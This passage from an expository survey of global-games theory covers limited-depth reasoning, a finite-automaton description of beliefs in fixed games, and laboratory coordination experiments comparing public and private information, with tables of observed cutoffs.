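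Heifetz and Kets (2018), in *Robust multiplicity with a grain of naiveté*, respond to the theorem by allowing for players whose reasoning has limited depth, in which case several outcomes may survive. A chain like the ones above suggests why. Suppose it starts with a player who knows that θ is 0.4 but does not reason about the other player. This player could take either action. So could a second player who expects to face the first, and a third who expects to face the second. Several possible outcomes can therefore spread along a chain that starts with someone who does not reason about the other player, just as a single outcome can spread along a chain that starts with someone who has a dominant action.

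### A finite description for a fixed game

The set of all possible beliefs is enormous. Even with two states, a first-order belief is a number between 0 and 1, a second-order belief is a probability distribution involving such numbers, and each further order is more complicated. *Strategic Type Spaces* (Gossner and Veiel, 2026) shows that very little of this complexity matters for iterated elimination once the game is fixed.

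They replace each type's beliefs with a list of the actions that survive each round of elimination. Type 2 in the step-by-step proof above is certain that θ is 0.4 and that the other player is certain that θ is 1.2. Its list is "both, both, invest, invest, …", where the first entry is the full set of actions before the first round. They prove that in any game with finitely many players, states and actions, a finite automaton (a diagram with finitely many nodes and arrows) generates exactly the lists that can occur. Each path along the arrows gives one list.

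The diagram can be finite because eliminated actions never return. A player with two actions can lose one at most once, so only the waiting time before that loss is unbounded. Gossner and Veiel show that these waiting times can affect the rest of the list in only finitely many ways.

For the investment game with θ equal to −0.4, 0.4 or 1.2, three nodes are enough: "both", "invest" and "stay out". Every path starts at "both" and either stays there forever or moves, after any number of rounds, to "invest" or "stay out" and remains there. Common knowledge of θ = 0.4 gives the path that never leaves "both". For any number of rounds, there are paths that match it for that long and then move to "invest", and others that then move to "stay out", which is Weinstein and Yildiz's result for this game.

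The timing is more complicated in one of Gossner and Veiel's examples. Two players choose a or b. In the good state each gets 1 if they match and 0 otherwise, while in the bad state b is dominant for player 1 and a is dominant for player 2. Player 1 can first be left with only b in an odd-numbered round and with only a in an even-numbered one, and the reverse holds for player 2. This is because a player who is fairly sure of facing someone with a dominant action copies that action, so a given player's choice switches with each step along the chain. The automaton therefore needs two "both" nodes, one for odd rounds and one for even rounds.

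Gossner and Veiel's lists are enough for iterated elimination but not always for equilibrium. Equilibrium outcomes can depend on how the players' types are correlated with each other and with the state, as in Morris and Ui's common-payoff game, and a list of surviving actions does not record this correlation. Whether a similar finite description exists for equilibrium outcomes is an open question.

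## What people do in laboratory coordination games

Experimenters can test the theory's claims that a small loss of common knowledge can change behaviour sharply and that, in games like the investment game, the change is towards the risk-dominant action. When the state is common knowledge, people may already play the equilibrium that survives noise, in which case adding noise would not change their behaviour. The clearest test of the first claim therefore starts with a game in which people play the efficient equilibrium under common knowledge, and then adds a little noise.

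### Public and private information in groups of 15

*The Theory of Global Games on Test* (Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels, 2004) compared public with private information in a currency-attack game. The working-paper version, *Speculative Attacks and Financial Architecture* (2001), describes 25 sessions of 15 players, with 345 students in Frankfurt and Barcelona. Thirteen sessions had public information and twelve had private.

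In each situation, a student chose between a safe action that paid 20 or 50 and a risky one that paid Y if enough of the group chose it and nothing otherwise. The computer drew the state Y from between 10 and 90. A higher Y raised the payoff from success and lowered the number of players needed, for example from 13 at Y = 30 to 8 at Y = 50. Everyone saw Y when information was public, but when it was private, each student saw Y plus an independent error of at most 10. The students made ten choices per round for 16 rounds, with feedback after each round, and the safe payoff changed after round 8.

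Most students used cutoffs. In 92% of cases, a newcomer's ten choices in a round were consistent with a cutoff and included no dominated action. This share did not differ significantly between the two kinds of information. The table gives the average cutoffs in the last four rounds of each stage. The efficient cutoff equals the safe payoff, because at any higher state everyone gains if all take the risk.

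| Safe payoff | Players needed at Y = 50 | Efficient cutoff | Predicted cutoff, private information | Observed, private | Observed, public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 20 | 32.4 | 29.8 | 26.3 |
| 20 | 8 | 20 | 41.8 | 42.0 | 37.8 |
| 50 | 5 | 50 | 61.0 | 55.2 | 53.0 |
| 50 | 8 | 50 | 66.0 | 57.0 | 52.6 |

With a safe payoff of 20, the theory predicted behaviour under private information well. With a safe payoff of 50, the students took the risk at much lower states than predicted. Public information lowered the cutoffs by 2 to 5 points, towards the efficient equilibrium. Taking away common knowledge therefore moved behaviour in the predicted direction, but not far. These sessions provide little evidence about the effect of a tiny amount of noise, because the errors were large, at up to 10.

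In the experiment by Heinemann and colleagues, the state at which the risky action began to succeed varied across groups about as much with public information as with private information. With a safe payoff of 20 and the larger number of players needed for success, its standard deviation was 4.5 with public information and 4.0 with private information. With a safe payoff of 50, the figures were 2.2 and 2.8. Public information therefore did not make behaviour less predictable. It might have done so if self-fulfilling expectations had led different groups to very different cutoffs. Within a session, public information made outcomes easier to predict. A single state separated all the failures from all the successes in 24 of 26 stages with public information, but in only 9 of 24 stages with private information, where an unlucky set of signals could make an attack fail.

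This does not show that other equilibria were impossible under public information, because the groups came from similar student populations and may have started with similar expectations. Cutoffs also depended on experience. When the safe payoff was 20, students who had already played with a safe payoff of 50 used cutoffs about 5 points lower than students who had not. Heinemann and colleagues suggest that the experienced students trusted the group more in the second stage because they had coordinated close to the efficient cutoff in the first.

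### Learning in pairs

The elimination argument requires more steps of reasoning than most people take. Cabrales, Nagel and Armenter (2007), in *Equilibrium selection through incomplete information in coordination games*, therefore designed a game in which a few steps are enough. The safe action pays X, which is equally likely to be 50, 60, 70, 80 or 90. The risky action pays 80 if both players choose it and nothing otherwise. When X is 50, both players earn more if both choose the risky action, but each needs to be at least 62.5% sure that the other will choose it for the risk to be worth taking.

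In one condition, both players saw X. In the other, each player privately saw one of five signals, each compatible with two or three neighbouring values of X. With these private signals, the only equilibrium is to play safe after every signal. The students played 50 rounds in groups of eight, with a randomly chosen partner each round.

Cabrales and colleagues also ran a low-stakes version, in which every gain or loss from switching actions is 40% as large. This doesn't change how confident players must be in each other, so the equilibria are the same. The table gives the share of risky choices at the lowest state or signal, over all rounds.

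| | Both players see X | Private signals |
|---|---|---|
| Original stakes | 62% | 33% |
| Low stakes | 71% | 73% |

At the original stakes, the two conditions started out similarly. With private signals, the share of risky choices then fell to about 12% by the final rounds. Convergence took about 30 rounds. At low stakes, only four of the eight groups with private signals converged on the safe action. Two converged on the risky action, and the other two were still mixing.

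Noise reliably led students to the risk-dominant action only when mistakes cost them enough money to learn from. Their written comments give no sign that they eliminated strategies step by step. They seem to have learned to avoid the risky action after it paid them nothing. Rubinstein doubted that real players would behave as his email game predicts, because "human beings do not use mathematical induction when reasoning", and Cabrales and colleagues conclude that he was partly right.

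### More precise private signals

Szkup and Trevino, in *Sentiments, strategic uncertainty, and information structures in coordination games*, come closest to the clear test described above. They paired 202 students at New York University, most of whom kept the same partner for 50 rounds. The state θ had a normal distribution with mean 50 and standard deviation 50. The safe action paid nothing. The risky action cost 18. It paid θ if θ was at least 100, or if θ was positive and both players chose it.

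If θ is common knowledge, any cutoff between 18 and 100 is an equilibrium. The efficient cutoff is 18 and the risk-dominant one is 36. With private signals there is a single equilibrium, and its cutoff rises as the signals become more precise, because the average state is well above the cost. When signals are noisy, a player who sees a low one suspects that θ is really higher and that the partner has probably seen a higher signal, and so is willing to take the risk. The player has less reason to think this when signals are precise.

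| Standard deviation of the errors | Predicted cutoff | Observed cutoff | Observed when students also reported beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 to 100 | 22.1 | – |
| 1 | 35.3 | 27.6 | 19.2 |
| 10 | 28.3 | 40.2 | 28.8 |
| 20 | 18.7 | 35.8 | 40.7 |

The cutoffs moved in the opposite direction to the prediction and were lowest when the signals were most precise. When θ was common knowledge, 77% of the students used the efficient cutoff of 18. Adding errors with a standard deviation of 1 should have raised the cutoff to about 35, but it rose only to 28 in one set of sessions and stayed near 19 in the other. The students also used nearly efficient cutoffs when they had precise signals and a new partner in every round.

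One reason the precise-signal cutoffs didn't climb to 35 may be that the incentive to raise them is tiny. Suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 1 and your partner uses a cutoff of 27.6. Your best reply is a cutoff of about 28.1. You would see a signal between the two only about once in 300 rounds, and when you did, you would lose about 2 tokens on average by taking the risk. As in the email game, the types who should deviate are very rare. The theory's unravelling takes many such steps, and these students played 50 rounds.

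This cannot explain the high cutoffs under noisy signals. With a standard deviation of 20 and a partner who uses a cutoff of 35.8, the best reply is a cutoff of about 28. A player who also uses 35.8 gives up about 3.5 tokens on average in one round out of 17. This loss is easier to notice, yet the students remained too cautious.

### Messages and other signals

There is less laboratory evidence on the email game itself. Binmore and Samuelson argued in 2001 that players would take more notice of the messages if they chose whether to send them or had to pay for them. Kawagoe and Takizawa (2012), in *An experimental study of e-mail games with strategic information transmission*, tested several versions of the game and found little support for this argument, and some results contradicted it. These results do not show that people ignore messages for the reason given in Rubinstein's proof.

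Fehr and Heinemann's experiment bears more directly on whether common knowledge makes a sharp difference. They gave players random signals unrelated to the payoffs. Players can coordinate on such a signal in equilibrium if it is public, but in their game no equilibrium allows this with private signals, however highly correlated. Yet highly correlated private signals did affect people's choices. Play moved gradually further from the risk-dominant action as signals became more correlated, whereas in theory the possibility of coordinating on them appears only when they are public.

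Cabrales and colleagues summarise two other results that fit the currency models. Cornand (2006) gave players both a public and a private signal, and they relied more on the public one. Costain and colleagues (2005) had players move in sequence and found two distinct kinds of outcome, both with and without complete information.

Knowing that a partner is well informed can also help. Stangenberg and Xu (2025) had players contribute to a project that needed an uncertain minimum amount. Letting players acquire private signals about the minimum raised the success rate by 12 percentage points. Letting them see whether their partner had acquired a signal raised it by another 11 points, mainly in pairs where both had acquired one. But players with shared goals can still fail to coordinate. Brocas and Carrillo (2025), in *Local Signals, Global Stakes*, placed players with identical interests in networks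 where they shared noisy signals only with their neighbours. Groups agreed on the correct action less often in larger networks with fewer local connections, where small pockets of players kept wrong beliefs.

### Explaining the gaps

Limited reasoning explains why people use cutoffs even under common knowledge. A cutoff is the best reply to others who use cutoffs or choose at random, so a player can adopt one without working through many levels of beliefs about others' beliefs. Heinemann and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people rarely went beyond three levels.

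But limited reasoning does not easily explain where the cutoffs lie. In the game with precise signals, a player who thinks the partner is tossing a coin should take the risk only above 36, which is again the risk-dominant cutoff. Szkup and Trevino find that a model of limited reasoning can match their data only if players who do not reason strategically also change their behaviour when signals become more precise. This assumption is hard to defend, since these players are supposed to choose without thinking about the game.

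Szkup and Trevino instead propose that people are too optimistic about others when signals are precise and too pessimistic when they are noisy. With precise signals, taking the risk at 27.6 makes sense only if a player is at least 65% sure that the partner will take it too, and at 19.2 only if the player is 94% sure. In the larger groups, Heinemann and colleagues could describe behaviour under public information well by assuming that each student expected every other student to take the risk with probability 2/3. They chose this number after seeing the data, so the good fit does not test the assumption.

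To check for optimism, Szkup and Trevino paid 58 of the students for accurate reports of their beliefs. Their beliefs about θ were close to correct, except that those with the noisiest signals gave the prior too little weight. This mistake cannot account for the results, because the predicted cutoff would rise with precision even if players ignored the prior altogether. As proposed, students with precise signals thought their partners were more likely to take the risk than the theory implies, and students with noisy signals thought they were less likely to.

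These reports also matched how often the students took the risk, so their beliefs about each other were accurate on average. They were optimistic only compared with an equilibrium that nobody was playing. Optimism may have led students to choose low cutoffs, or watching a partner with a low cutoff may have made them confident. The averages cover ranges of signals 10 points wide. When the errors have a standard deviation of 1, such averages can't show what a player exactly at the cutoff believed, which is the belief the theory depends on.

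Differences in attitudes to risk are a less plausible explanation, because the same population of students would have to love risk when their signals are precise and dislike it when the signals are noisy.

Szkup and Trevino (2025) provide further evidence that the difficulty lies in predicting other people. They compared a game with a version of it that was an individual decision. Subjects bought too much information in both versions but relied too heavily on their private information only in the game. In *Information acquisition and self-selection in coordination games*, Szkup and Trevino found the earlier pattern again when players chose their own precision. Those who chose more precise signals set lower cutoffs than predicted, and those who chose less precise signals set higher ones. This result is harder to interpret, because people who choose precise signals may be bolder to begin with.

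Some changes to the design would help to separate the explanations:

- **A computer as partner.** If the players know the computer's cutoff, they have no reason to be optimistic or pessimistic about it. Any remaining error must come from how they reason about signals and payoffs.
- **More signals near the cutoff.** If players stay at low cutoffs because they seldom see a signal that would teach them otherwise, then drawing more such signals, or raising the stakes, should move them towards the equilibrium.
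- **Earlier questions about beliefs.** Players who report high confidence before receiving any feedback cannot have learned it from their partners.

### The limits of the evidence

Each experiment tests only a few information structures. Szkup and Trevino used three sizes of independent, normally distributed error, whereas Kajii and Morris's robustness test covers every rare change in payoffs. An event with a probability of 0.001 would probably never happen to a given pair in 50 rounds, so it could affect their behaviour only if they took it into account in advance.

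The two main noisy-signal designs also cannot be used to test whether the kind of noise matters. Basteck and colleagues cite the experiments of Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels as evidence that the global-game selection is useful for predicting behaviour. But those experiments used identical players with two actions, and Szkup and Trevino used two players with two actions, so in both cases the predicted outcome does not depend on the kind of noise. Testing this would require a game like the three-player ring, with errors ranked in one order in some sessions and the other order in the rest.

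Experimenters cannot create full common knowledge of payoffs. They control how much money the players receive, but not how much each player dislikes risk or cares about fairness, so a session with "complete information" may itself be one of the nearby games with incomplete information. Cabrales and colleagues suggest that this lack of common knowledge may be why their two conditions gave such similar results.

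The changing payoffs may also matter. All three of the main experiments drew a new state for every decision, even when everyone could see it. Van Huyck, Viriyavipart and Brown (2025), in *When less information is good enough*, point to an experiment from 2000 in which varying the payoffs each round produced an unusually high level of efficient coordination. People who play the same game repeatedly, or only once, might behave differently.

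Finally, a stable cutoff need not be an equilibrium, as Szkup and Trevino's sessions with precise signals show.
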